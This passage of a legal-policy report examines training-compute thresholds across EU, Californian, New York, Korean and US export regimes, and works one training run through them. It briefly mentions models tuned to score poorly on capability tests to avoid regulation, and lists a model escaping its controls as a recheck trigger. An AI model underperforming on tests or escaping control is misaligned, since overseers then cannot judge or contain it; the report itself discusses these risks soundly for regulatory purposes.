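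A developer can also come under the Act through a customer. Suppose a San Francisco company licenses its model to a Texas software firm, which builds it into a product sold in Germany. The San Francisco company is the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU. If it has, the Texas firm becomes the provider. A developer that wants to stay out of the EU should put the exclusion in its licence, and the licensee should read that clause before selling in Europe.

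### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 cumulative operations. The decree adds two conditions: the AI system must use the most advanced technology, and its risks must be capable of broadly and seriously affecting people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

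When the law took effect, the Ministry of Science and ICT indicated that no existing system met all three conditions. Outside researchers had already estimated that a few American models took more than 10^26 operations to train, so either the extra conditions exclude those models or the ministry did not have the developers' figures. Almost a year later, the ministry's view may no longer hold, so a developer above the threshold cannot safely rely on it.

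A company responsible for a covered system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Larger foreign companies must also appoint a representative in the country, under tests based on revenue and Korean users rather than compute.

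The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. If a company fails to assess a model's risks, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem and can fine it only for disobeying that order. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, until 22 January 2027 or later. The duties still apply during this grace period, which the ministry may have extended, so counsel may want to check its current end date.

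### A presumption compared with a fixed definition

California's threshold is part of a fixed definition. A foundation model above 10^26 operations is a frontier model however harmless it is, and a model below that is not one however dangerous it is. The EU's threshold decides who has to make the argument. In South Korea, passing the threshold is necessary but not sufficient. Three hypothetical general-purpose models show the difference:

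| Model | European Union | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 operations, as capable as the best | Systemic risk if the Commission designates it | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^25 operations, far behind the best | Systemic risk unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Not covered | Not covered |
| 1.2 × 10^26 operations, far behind the best | Systemic risk unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Frontier model | Probably not covered, because it is not at the most advanced level |

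A fixed definition is easier to plan around, because once a developer has a reliable compute total, its lawyer can usually tell whether the model is covered without asking a regulator. But nobody can correct an obvious mistake without changing the law.

The EU can correct mistakes in both directions, but it needs officials who can judge a model's capabilities, sometimes from forecasts made before training. Developers also cannot easily predict whether a rebuttal will succeed, because the Commission has not published a decision accepting or rejecting one. A company just above 10^25 operations should therefore budget for the full duties even if it expects its rebuttal to succeed. A company just below the threshold with an exceptionally capable model could still be designated, although its duties would not begin until the Commission notified it.

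The Korean test looks the most lenient because the government would presumably have to show that a system meets every condition before enforcing the law. But "most advanced" is vague, and a developer that decides its model is not among the most advanced has no ruling to rely on if the ministry later disagrees. The developer should record its reasons, with benchmark comparisons from the time of release.

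## Whether training compute is a good legal trigger

How much weight a compute threshold deserves depends on how well training compute predicts danger. The case for using it has four premises:

1. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable.
2. More capable models can do more harm.
3. A developer can estimate compute before training starts.
4. Large training runs cost so much that a high threshold leaves small developers alone.

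The debate took shape in 2024, when Heim and Koessler defended compute as a first filter and compared thresholds above, at and below the level of the best models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises their scheme and puts these thresholds at 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 operations. By early 2025, a released model had passed the highest of them. Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changed too quickly, for such thresholds to work. Researchers have since measured some of what both sides predicted.

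### Does more compute still mean more capability?

Among models of the same period, those trained with more compute mostly score higher on benchmarks, though the relationship is rough. When a developer does not publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, uses this relationship to estimate it from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

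It weakens over time, because better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated how fast. The researchers merged many benchmarks into a single capability scale and assumed a simple relationship:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation shared one training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

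exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k, which differed between the Llama generations, so the plausible range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Among other estimates, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a factor of 2 to 6. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, guesses 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Scher's calculation in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 60 as a weighted average across capability levels and 16 as the median.

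This uncertainty matters a great deal to anyone writing a threshold into a statute. Suppose a certain dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today. The compute needed in three years would be:

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 50 times | 8 × 10^20 |

In the slow case, the EU's threshold would still cover the model. In the middle case, only the lowest thresholds would cover it, such as the 10^23 operations for notifying Treasury of an investment. No threshold would cover it in the fast case.

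Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that efficiency gains may mostly help developers who already have large clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer training methods and found that the advantage of the newer ones grows with scale. A decade of progress may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20 at 10^16 operations, but by an estimated factor of about 3,360 at 10^22. If that is right, a small laboratory cannot catch up simply by adopting the latest methods. But as Ho points out, the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, so the larger figures are long extrapolations, and they leave out improvements in data and later training.

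Comparisons between individual models are less kind to the premise. In a table from Epoch AI with entries up to June 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scores about 150 on Epoch's capability index and took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train. Grok 4, which xAI released nine months earlier, scores about 147 and took an estimated 5 × 10^26. The margins of error on the scores overlap, so it is fair to call the models equal, yet one used about 50 times as much compute. On these estimates Grok 4 is a frontier model in California, while V4 Pro falls just short even of the EU's threshold. (The estimate for V4 Pro is far too rough to suggest that DeepSeek aimed for that.)

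OpenAI's models show the same problem. Epoch puts GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26 operations and its much stronger successor, GPT-5, at 6.6 × 10^25, though it labels the second figure speculative. If both estimates are right, GPT-4.5 is above the American threshold and GPT-5 is below it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that OpenAI was short of chips and had found ways to improve a model after pretraining with less compute. Epoch's researchers expected the next generation to return to larger runs, so GPT-5 may be an exception.

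Some developers also use training compute more efficiently than others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. If the least efficient developer needs 10^26 operations, the most efficient could reach the same capability with about 1.6 × 10^24. A compute threshold therefore falls hardest on the least efficient developers, who are not necessarily the most dangerous.

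### Distillation and reasoning at run time

Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another model (its teacher), further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. One reply is that the law already covers the developer that trained the teacher. Another is that a law can count the teacher's operations too, as the AI Diffusion Rule sometimes did. The second reply works only if regulators know which model was the teacher, and a developer that copied a rival's model without permission is unlikely to report it.

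Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does when it answers. A "reasoning" model can generate thousands of words of intermediate steps, or try a problem many times, before it responds. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found none that imposes a duty based on this run-time computing. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list heavy run-time computing as one of four ways to get frontier abilities from a model below the threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a trained model.

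Reasoning probably has a large effect on capability. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Part of that gain comes from training models to reason, which California counts, and the rest comes from computation done when customers use the model.

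A separate threshold for run-time compute would be hard to apply, because the amount used depends on the customer. The same model might be harmless when a customer spends $1 per question and dangerous when the customer spends $10,000. Using training compute only to decide which models need testing, and then testing those models with as much run-time compute as a determined attacker could afford, would be better.

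### What the threshold is meant to catch

General capability is a reasonable sign of danger for chatbots and agents, since the knowledge that makes a model a good biology tutor also makes it more useful to someone planning an attack. It is a poor sign for specialised models. In mid-2025, Epoch searched for models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none in biology. Evo 2, the DNA model, used about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. A model that designed viruses could be dangerous without approaching the main thresholds. This concern was part of Governor Newsom's reason for vetoing SB 1047. A lower threshold for models trained on biological data helps, and Treasury's investment rule has one, but none of the three state frontier laws does.

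People who accept the same evidence want opposite amendments because they disagree about which models the law should cover. Some want it to cover any model that can do a particular kind of harm, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen. The compute needed to train such a model falls every year, so the threshold would have to fall with it, as *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for catastrophically dangerous models. The paper warns that the threshold can't keep falling forever, because eventually someone could train such a model on a cluster too small to monitor.

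Others want the law to cover the newest models because nobody yet knows what they can do. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch, so a threshold with this aim has to rise. A fixed number serves both aims less well over time, because it misses more and more models that have reached a dangerous level and covers more and more that are no longer unusual. The FRONTIER Act bill would let an official raise the threshold but not lower it, which suits only the second aim.

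### Measuring early and sparing small developers

The strongest argument for a compute threshold is that developers can measure compute early, but a developer can also plan around a number it knows in advance. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions the worry that companies will stay just below 10^26 operations, but it names none that has. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that stopping early could leave a model more error-prone, and that developers might choose designs because they use fewer operations. Such avoidance seems likely only for training runs planned near the threshold. A company planning 1.2 × 10^26 operations could trim a sixth of its run and lose little. One planning 5 × 10^26 would have to give up four-fifths, which is a lot to sacrifice to avoid some paperwork and a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Stricter duties, such as the continuing assessments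 in the FRONTIER Act, would make trimming more attractive.

As for small developers, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each only once or twice a year. That was a fair description in 2025, but it will get less accurate if the threshold stays put. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast the number of notable models above 10^26 operations by extrapolating investment, chip prices, the length of training runs and the spread of models below the largest:

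| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

These figures leave out fine-tuned versions and unannounced models. By mid-2025, Epoch had already identified 33 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22.

Falling prices also make it easier for smaller companies to reach the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour and half of peak speed, 10^26 operations on H100s cost about $112 million. Epoch finds that chip performance per dollar has been improving by 49 per cent a year. If rental prices fall accordingly, the same run will cost about $50 million in two years and $23 million in four, an amount many start-ups can raise.

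A compute threshold alone would eventually cover small developers. A California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 in 2025 to avoid overburdening start-ups. A later Assembly analysis describes a $500 million revenue test, with lighter duties for developers that meet only the compute threshold.

### Can outsiders tell whom the law covers?

Epoch's 2026 table lists training compute estimates above 10^26 operations for three models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton likewise wrote in May 2026 that only a handful of models were believed to have passed that threshold. Yet Anthropic, which developed none of the three, published a compliance framework in December 2025, just before a California law with that threshold took effect.

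Anthropic may have passed 10^26 operations without publishing the figure, or started a training run that would pass it, which is enough to make it a frontier developer in California. It may also have wanted one document that covered the EU's lower threshold too, or it may have been cautious. An outsider cannot tell which of these innocent explanations is right, because SB 53 does not require a transparency report to state the model's training compute.

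Outside estimates cannot settle the matter either. The table gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5, all of which score higher than the three models above the threshold. The available estimates also change. Epoch's 2025 count put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, above it. The later table puts GPT-4.5 well above the threshold and gives no figure for Opus 4. Epoch acknowledges this uncertainty, and it does not use benchmark scores to estimate the compute of reasoning models, which now include most leading models.

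Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training compute was within a factor of five of California's threshold in 2023, and that Grok 3 passed the threshold in February 2025. These estimates contradict Brookings's claims that no current model meets the threshold and that it is several orders of magnitude above current training runs.

Satellite images and company accounts don't help much either. Epoch AI can estimate a laboratory's total computing capacity, but most of that capacity goes to experiments and to serving customers. It found that final training runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's. OpenAI's share was about $480 million out of $5 billion, spread over all the models it released.

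The public has to take a developer's word for whether it is above the threshold. Regulators can demand records, but they too depend on what the company wrote down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no regime has an independent technical way to check reported compute or to confirm that a developer has disclosed all its runs. A modest improvement would be to require each transparency report to state whether the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a penalty for lying. This would not prove the figure, but it would give employees and auditors a specific claim to contradict.

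### The alternatives and what each costs

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, treats any threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what a regulator can measure. Each alternative to compute strikes a different balance between the two.

Revenue is the easiest trigger to verify, because companies already keep audited accounts. But regulators can learn almost nothing about a model from its developer's revenue, so a well-funded start-up with few sales avoids the heavier state duties.

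**Spending** is a better trigger than training compute, and total research spending would include the experiments and later training that make a model efficient. But a spending test would shift with chip prices, and a company can spend heavily on AI without building anything dangerous.

**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what matters. The June 2026 order on voluntary testing uses one for cyber abilities, and Sexton wants statutory definitions to move toward such tests. But the developer has to train the model first, and the tests are imperfect. Ho notes that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without the same improvement in real use. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could tune a model to score poorly without making it equally weak in real use.

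**Official designation** can cover a model that every formula misses, but it requires expert officials and makes the law less predictable, as in the EU. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which had no threshold, showed how disruptive that unpredictability can be when officials have few published criteria to follow.

**The number of users** is a bad measure of catastrophic risk, though it is a sensible measure of how far a fault in a popular product would spread. Only a small group of trusted partners had access to Claude Mythos 5 when Commerce restricted it, and a model that its developer uses only internally has no customers. Users can also be counted only after release, when some of the harm may already have happened.

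Most regimes already combine compute with something else:

| Regime | Compute test | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | Revenue, for the heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending, for the heavier duties |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer can rebut; Commission can designate smaller models, partly on capability and number of users |
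| South Korea | 10^26 | Most advanced technology, and a broad and serious risk |
| US outbound investment rule | 10^23 to 10^25 | Chinese ownership or location; type of data; intended use, which can apply whatever the compute |

A second test used alongside a compute threshold can add models to a law's coverage or remove them. In the American frontier laws and in South Korea, the extra tests only narrow who owes the duties, while the EU can designate additional models. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models than any current American state law, and the EU's lower threshold is only part of the reason.

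Adding tests also makes it less clear who has to comply. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, though critical of compute, think a multi-part qualitative test would be worse because the uncertainty would chill innovation. LawAI, a legal research group, would keep compute thresholds, pair them with other tools, and have a capable body update them regularly.

The evidence on efficiency favours a two-stage trigger. Developers of models above a fairly low compute threshold would only have to test them and report the results, which would determine whether the heavier duties applied. Small specialised models would fall below this threshold and still need their own, and governments would have to agree on the tests. But the number of developers involved would be manageable. At 10^25 operations, the duty to test would have applied to between 33 and 55 of the models Epoch had examined by mid-2025, many of them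 from the same few companies.

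## Checking one training run against every regime, and why counsel must recheck

Suppose an American AI company has revenue of $700 million in 2026 and has never trained a model above 10^26 operations. On 15 December its board approves a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations on 30,000 rented H100 chips in Texas. Training starts on 1 February 2027, and on 1 June the company begins selling the model in New York, California and the European Union. Several engineers with access to the weights are foreign nationals on work visas. A hospital group has supplied notes on 50,000 patients for the last stage of training.

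The total compute is the sum of the compute used for pretraining, generating text during reinforcement learning, updating the weights from that text, and fine-tuning on the hospital notes.

8.3 × 10^25 + 2.2 × 10^25 + 1.3 × 10^25 + 0.2 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26

At half their peak speed, the chips pass 10^25 operations on 8 February and 10^26 around 20 April, and finish the training run around 5 May.

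### The first answers

| Regime | Does it apply? | From when | What the company owes | What would reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, with the heavier duties | Start of training | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports; transparency report at release | A total of 10^26 or less |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, with the heavier duties | First development, release or use in New York | Registration beforehand; then much the same as in California, with faster incident reports | A total of 10^26 or less, or no link to New York |
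| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not | First business in Illinois | Nothing yet | An Illinois customer |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with systemic risk presumed | Approval of the plan | Notice by 29 December 2026; risk assessment and security; EU representative before release | A clear exclusion of EU use, or a successful rebuttal |
| South Korea | No | – | Nothing | Korean users, if the model also meets the decree's other conditions |
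| Federal reporting and testing | No | – | Nothing; the 2023 order is revoked and testing is voluntary | A signed testing agreement, or a new statute |
| Export rules on chips | No licence needed in Texas | Before any chip goes abroad | Nothing | A move to another country |
| Export rules on weights | No licence because of compute | On receipt of a BIS letter | Nothing yet | A BIS letter, or a military user |
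| Outbound investment rule | No | Before a deal closes | Nothing | A Chinese joint venture, or Chinese ownership of half the company |
| HIPAA | Yes | Receipt of the notes | A permitted basis for using them, and safeguards | Proper de-identification before the notes arrive |
| Data security rule | No | Before anyone covered gets access | Nothing | An engineer who moves to Shanghai and keeps access to the notes |

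The European deadline comes first, nearly five weeks before training starts. A company that waits until its release date to consult a European lawyer will have missed the deadline by five months.

New York's timing is less clear. EconoTimes gives 1 January 2027 as the registration deadline, but this company becomes a frontier developer only when training starts on 1 February. If nobody in New York works on the model, the company could arguably register as late as May. But if one engineer in a Manhattan office helps run the training, the company could count as developing the model partly in New York, so it should register before February.

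The company is a frontier developer under California's SB 53 only if the 2.2 × 10^25 operations used to generate text count toward the total. Without them, the total is 9.8 × 10^25. SB 53 probably counts them, so the company should comply, but its lawyers should know that the whole state analysis depends on this reading.

### Changing one fact at a time

If the company cuts pretraining until the total is 9 × 10^25, the three state laws no longer apply. The EU duties stay the same because the run is still nine times the European threshold. The rules on the hospital notes also stay the same.

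This works only if the estimate is accurate. A total 12 per cent higher than planned would cross California's threshold, while the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent, so an estimate that satisfies the Commission may be too imprecise to show whether the run stays below California's threshold. SB 53 also leaves open whether to count computation repeated after a crash.

If each later update takes 2 × 10^24 operations and builds on the one before, the sixth takes the model over the threshold. Six separate variants of the original model would stay under it, at 9.2 × 10^25 each. If a planning document from December already lists the six successive updates, California could argue that the company intended to pass 10^26 and was a frontier developer from the first day.

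Suppose instead that the run stays at 1.2 × 10^26 but revenue is $400 million. The company is still a frontier developer. In California and New York it owes transparency reports at release and incident reports, but no framework, risk summaries or registration, and the penalty sections of both laws do not cover it. In Europe its position is slightly worse than the larger company's, because its maximum fine is a larger share of its revenue. The maximum is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the larger company that is 3 per cent, or about $21 million. For this one, 3 per cent is only $12 million, so the €15 million maximum applies.

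A takeover could undo the benefit of lower revenue. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) counts what a developer "together with its affiliates" earned in the preceding calendar year, but does not specify whether they had to be affiliates during that year. If a corporation that earned $2 billion in 2026 buys the company in July 2027, then on a cautious reading the company becomes a large frontier developer on the day the deal closes.

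The last change moves the original run to a data centre in Malaysia, whose operator also rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore firm with a Chinese parent. The state laws and the AI Act apply as before. But the rented chips total about 15.8 million TPP, which is above the export threshold of 12 million.

This could affect the American company as well as the operator. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the control as covering chips destined for data centres that provide this much computing power to such a customer. Read literally, that includes chips meant for the American company's own racks in the same data centre. If 10,000 of its chips have not arrived, their supplier may need a licence because of a neighbour's 1,000 chips. The supplier may need a licence to ship to Malaysia in any case, unless the American company counts as the end user.

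If the operator was already serving the Chinese-owned firm before the rule appeared, it needs a licence by 17 February, 16 days into the run. Without one, the operator may struggle to get replacement chips. The American company should therefore ask about the operator's other large customers before it signs, and make the operator promise to disclose new ones.

The company could also need a licence itself if its chips sit idle after 5 May and it sublets 1,000 of them to the Singapore firm, because it could then be the "other party making the transfer" under the rule. If the Chinese parent owned the operator rather than owning the customer, the data security rule could apply to storing the hospital notes with the operator.

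### Why the answers need counsel

In the Malaysian version, the chip supplier, the operator and the American company could each need a licence for a different act. The state duties apply only to the developer, while the HIPAA duties apply to both the developer and the hospital group. The developer can therefore learn little about its own legal position from a cloud provider's assurance that the provider complies with export law.

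Several terms that decide whether a rule applies also require legal judgement, such as "knowledge" in the export and investment rules and "intends" in SB 53. The EU's two-week deadline depends on what a developer knows, too. If an engineer writes in an email that a run will "probably" pass 10^26, that could matter differently under each test.

SB 53 also uses three similar phrases for different purposes. "Material modifications" to a model add to its compute total. Releasing a "substantially modified" model requires a new transparency report. A "material modification" to the safety framework requires the company to publish the new version. The company writes part of the second test, because its framework must describe how it decides when a changed model needs a new report. Engineers may want few changes to require one, but a large developer that breaks its own framework can owe a penalty.

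Secondary sources are a poor substitute for this work. Counsel Stack's *§ 1422 — Violations* (2026) lists a New York penalty of up to $10 million from text that the legislature replaced in March. In the amended text from the New York State Senate, section 1422 covers incident reporting. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* makes the common mistake of defining training compute as operations "per second".

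Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says that many substantive duties begin in 2028, while Wilson Sonsini (2026) says that most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. Both summaries are accurate, but a company that read only the first could miss the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident in March 2027.

Privilege is another reason to involve lawyers. American law generally protects confidential exchanges between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. The company can ask whether its generated text counts, and explain why it fears the answer, with less risk that the exchange will later appear in a lawsuit. The protection does not cover the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn* in 1981, so copying a lawyer on the compute log does not make the log privileged. Forwarding the lawyer's advice to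 a cloud provider or an auditor can end the protection. The company should keep its factual records and legal analysis in separate files.

Europe is stricter. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has limited this protection to advice from independent lawyers qualified in Europe, which excludes a company's in-house lawyers. The Commission enforces both competition law and the AI Act's rules on models, so it may take the same view under the Act. A candid opinion on whether the model presents systemic risk should therefore come from an outside lawyer qualified in Europe.

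The penalties differ in kind as well as size. SB 53 relies on civil penalties, the European Commission can restrict sales of the model as well as impose fines, and individuals can go to prison for wilful export violations. An employee under investigation for an export violation may need a separate lawyer, because the company's lawyer represents the company.

No single lawyer is likely to know all of this. An export-controls lawyer and an employment lawyer should together review the chips, the weights and the foreign engineers' access, since excluding staff by citizenship can itself be illegal. A health-privacy lawyer should read the hospital contract before the notes arrive. The company also needs its European lawyer, someone who knows how state attorneys general investigate, and an investment lawyer if Chinese money is involved on either side. The general counsel can then combine their advice.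 Levi and colleagues suggest working out how to fit the Illinois duties into existing programmes for California and New York.

### What engineers must record

Lawyers cannot reconstruct a training run from memory, so record-keeping has to start before training does. The short paper *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists facts that companies could share in advance, such as the expected start and end dates, the expected compute, and a description of the training data, including any biological sequences. The same list makes a good first page for the company's own file.

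After that, engineers should log the operations in each stage separately, with generated text, repeated work and abandoned experiments on their own lines. The laws treat these differently, and a single total would not show the 2.2 × 10^25 operations that the result under California law depends on.

The cloud provider's invoice is a useful check, and Heim and Koessler count such outside verification among the advantages of compute thresholds. For this run, it should show about 67 million chip-hours. That comes to 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 50 per cent of peak speed, but 9.6 × 10^25 at 40 per cent, which is below the state threshold. The invoice does not show which figure is right, so engineers need to keep a record of the speed the chips achieved.

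Each variant of the model also needs an entry listing its parent model and the operations added. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes in its *Issue Brief* that developers report only on the best variant of each base model in a six-month period, because reporting on every variant would be expensive and add little. The proposal is sensible, but California and New York have not adopted it.

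The remaining records concern places, people and data:

- for each group of chips, the site, the operator, the dates of use, any links to other sites, and any subletting;
- for each copy of the weights, including checkpoints and copies on European servers, where it is and who holds it;
- for each person who can reach the weights, the country they work from, their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and every occasion on which they opened a file;
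- for each dataset, its source, the contract that allows its use, the number of people in it, and the method of de-identification;
- the electricity used, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists energy consumption among the contents of the technical documentation.

New York and California both require developers to keep the unredacted version of published documents for five years. Export records must generally be kept for five years too, and counsel should set a longer period where the government has longer to bring a case. The contract may, however, require the company to return or delete the hospital notes much sooner.

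### When to check again

National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to keep rechecking whether the law covers them. For this run, natural points to recheck are the board's approval, the start of training, when total compute approaches 10^26 operations, and the week before release. Several known dates fall between these points or soon after them.

| Date | What happens | What to recheck |
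|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York and Illinois laws take effect; California's first review of its definitions is due | Registration, incident procedures, 2026 revenue, and any proposal for a new threshold |
| 3 January 2027 | The new Congress begins and unpassed bills lapse | Reintroduced bills and their preemption clauses |
| 10 January 2027 | BIS's suspension of its Affiliates Rule ends | Who owns each customer and supplier |
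| 19 January 2027 | Comments close on the November export rule | Whether BIS has changed or suspended it |
| 22 January 2027 | South Korea's grace period on fines may end | Any Korean users |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90-day period for existing data centres ends | The licence of any foreign data-centre operator |
| 13 March 2027 | Treasury's new investment rules are due | Chinese investors, subsidiaries and joint ventures |
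| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit duties begin | Any business in Illinois, and the choice of auditor |

The Affiliates Rule, an interim final rule of September 2025, extends the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they own at least half. It was in force for only six weeks before it was suspended. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but four days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a two-month extension. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) describes the suspension as lasting both "through" and "until" 10 January 2027, so it is unclear whether the rule would return on the 10th or the 11th. A company planning to ship chips that weekend should wait until the date is clarified.

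The close of comments on 19 January changes nothing by itself, since the export rule already binds.

Other changes come without a date. The company should ask counsel to look again whenever:

- the planned total rises, a new training stage appears, or an estimate comes within 30 per cent of a threshold;
- revenue approaches $500 million, or a merger or new investor changes who controls the company;
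- the company starts selling in another state or country, including through a customer's product;
- chips or copies of the weights move, or a data-centre operator changes hands or takes on a large new customer;
- an engineer relocates abroad, or the training data gains a new source;
- a court blocks a state law, BIS adds a country to its list, or the European Commission proposes a new threshold;
- someone steals the weights, the model escapes its controls, or a letter or subpoena arrives from a government.

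The company should call counsel the same day as a theft, an escape or a government letter, since it may have 24 hours or less to act.
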